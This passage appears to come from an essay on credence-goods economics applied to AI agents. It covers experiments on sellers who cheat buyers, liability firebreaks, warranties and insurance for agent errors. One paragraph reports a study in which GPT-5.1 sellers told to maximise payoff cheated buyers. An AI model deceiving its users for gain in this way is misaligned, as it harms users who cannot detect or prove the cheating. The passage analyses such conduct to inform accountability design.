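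Standard theory predicted that verifiability would work just as well, because sellers would charge 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, earn 4 points either way, and have no reason to cheat. Instead, sellers most often charged 6 and 8, which earned them 4 points from the minor treatment and only 2 from the major one. They could therefore earn more by providing the minor treatment to everyone and billing for it honestly. The rule ensured that buyers received the treatment they were billed for, but not that it was the treatment they needed. Dulleck and colleagues therefore withdraw an earlier endorsement of the advice to have a mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk. An agent's trace has the same weakness when it shows that the agent read nine web pages but not whether nine were enough.

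Reputation attracted more buyers but did not make sellers more honest. Buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, and those with minor problems never found out how the seller would have handled a major one. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which buyers always detected cheating and reputation had a much larger effect.

Even with no rule in force, 27% of the sellers provided the right treatment in every round, but buyers had no way to identify them in advance.

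AI agents behave somewhat differently in the same game. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. Liability again brought every buyer into the market, and verifiability again had little effect. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, reputation cut the buyers' total income from $160 to $55, because buyers kept returning to low-priced sellers that cheated them. When sellers had no stated objective, reputation raised it from $103 to $184. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the total payoff eliminated most of the cheating, even without any rule. An earlier set of simulations, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), also found that competition did not seem to discipline AI sellers.

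Both experiments concern sellers who know the right treatment and can choose to withhold it. But many of an agent's errors are honest mistakes, which a rule can't prevent by forbidding them. Making the company behind the agent liable would compensate the user and give the company a reason to prevent errors, but it would not guarantee a good result the way liability did in the game.

### Warranties, insurance and liability

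Three of the four rules already apply to AI agents, at least partly. There is competition, since several companies sell similar products. Users can learn something about an agent's reputation from their own experience, reviews and benchmarks, and traces provide a rough form of verifiability. Liability, which worked best in the experiment, is the least developed. Tomašev and colleagues say existing frameworks lack satisfactory ways to assign it.

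A company can be liable for what its AI system tells a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misled about bereavement discounts. The case concerned advice rather than a task carried out by an agent, and the error was easy to prove because the passenger had a screenshot of the conversation and the airline's website contradicted the chatbot.

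Liability is harder to assign when one agent passes work to others. For example, a travel agent's AI might hire a second agent to find hotels, which hires a third to handle payment. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything done further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. The user would then know whom to hold responsible, but would still have to show that something had gone wrong.

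A warranty is weaker evidence of an agent's quality when users can't detect and prove most of its errors. Suppose a company promises $500 for every wrong result. If users claim for every error, the warranty costs $10 per task for an agent that is wrong 2% of the time and $100 for one that is wrong 20% of the time. Only the maker of the better agent can afford to offer it, so the warranty is evidence of quality. If users can detect and prove only a tenth of the errors, the costs fall to $1 and $10. The maker of the worse agent could then offer the same warranty and raise its price to cover the cost.

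Insurance can pay the user even when nobody is at fault, and some insurers already sell cover for losses caused by AI errors. Insurance suits losses with a clear date and amount, such as a missed flight. An insurer could also pay for audits that no single customer could afford, since a $10,000 audit shared by 5,000 customers costs each of them $2. But an insurer that relies on claims alone won't learn about errors that customers never notice.

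To win compensation for a bad result, a user generally has to notice it, prove that it fell short of what the company promised, and show that it caused a loss. The buyer of the $94,000 licence can't tell that the result was bad. The manager may be unable to show that the report caused a loss. If the firm starts selling in Canada and loses $50,000, the cause could be an error in the report or badly priced lamps. Dulleck and colleagues describe similar difficulties in medicine. A patient may know that a treatment didn't stop the pain but be unable to prove it in court, and recovery also depends on what the patient does.

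A contract could avoid some of these difficulties by specifying steps instead of results. For example, the company behind a purchasing agent could promise to have it get quotes from three vendors and keep a record of them. If the record contains only one quote, the buyer doesn't need to know the lowest price the vendor would have accepted to prove that the company broke its promise. But if the agent collected all three quotes and then bargained badly, the buyer would have no claim.
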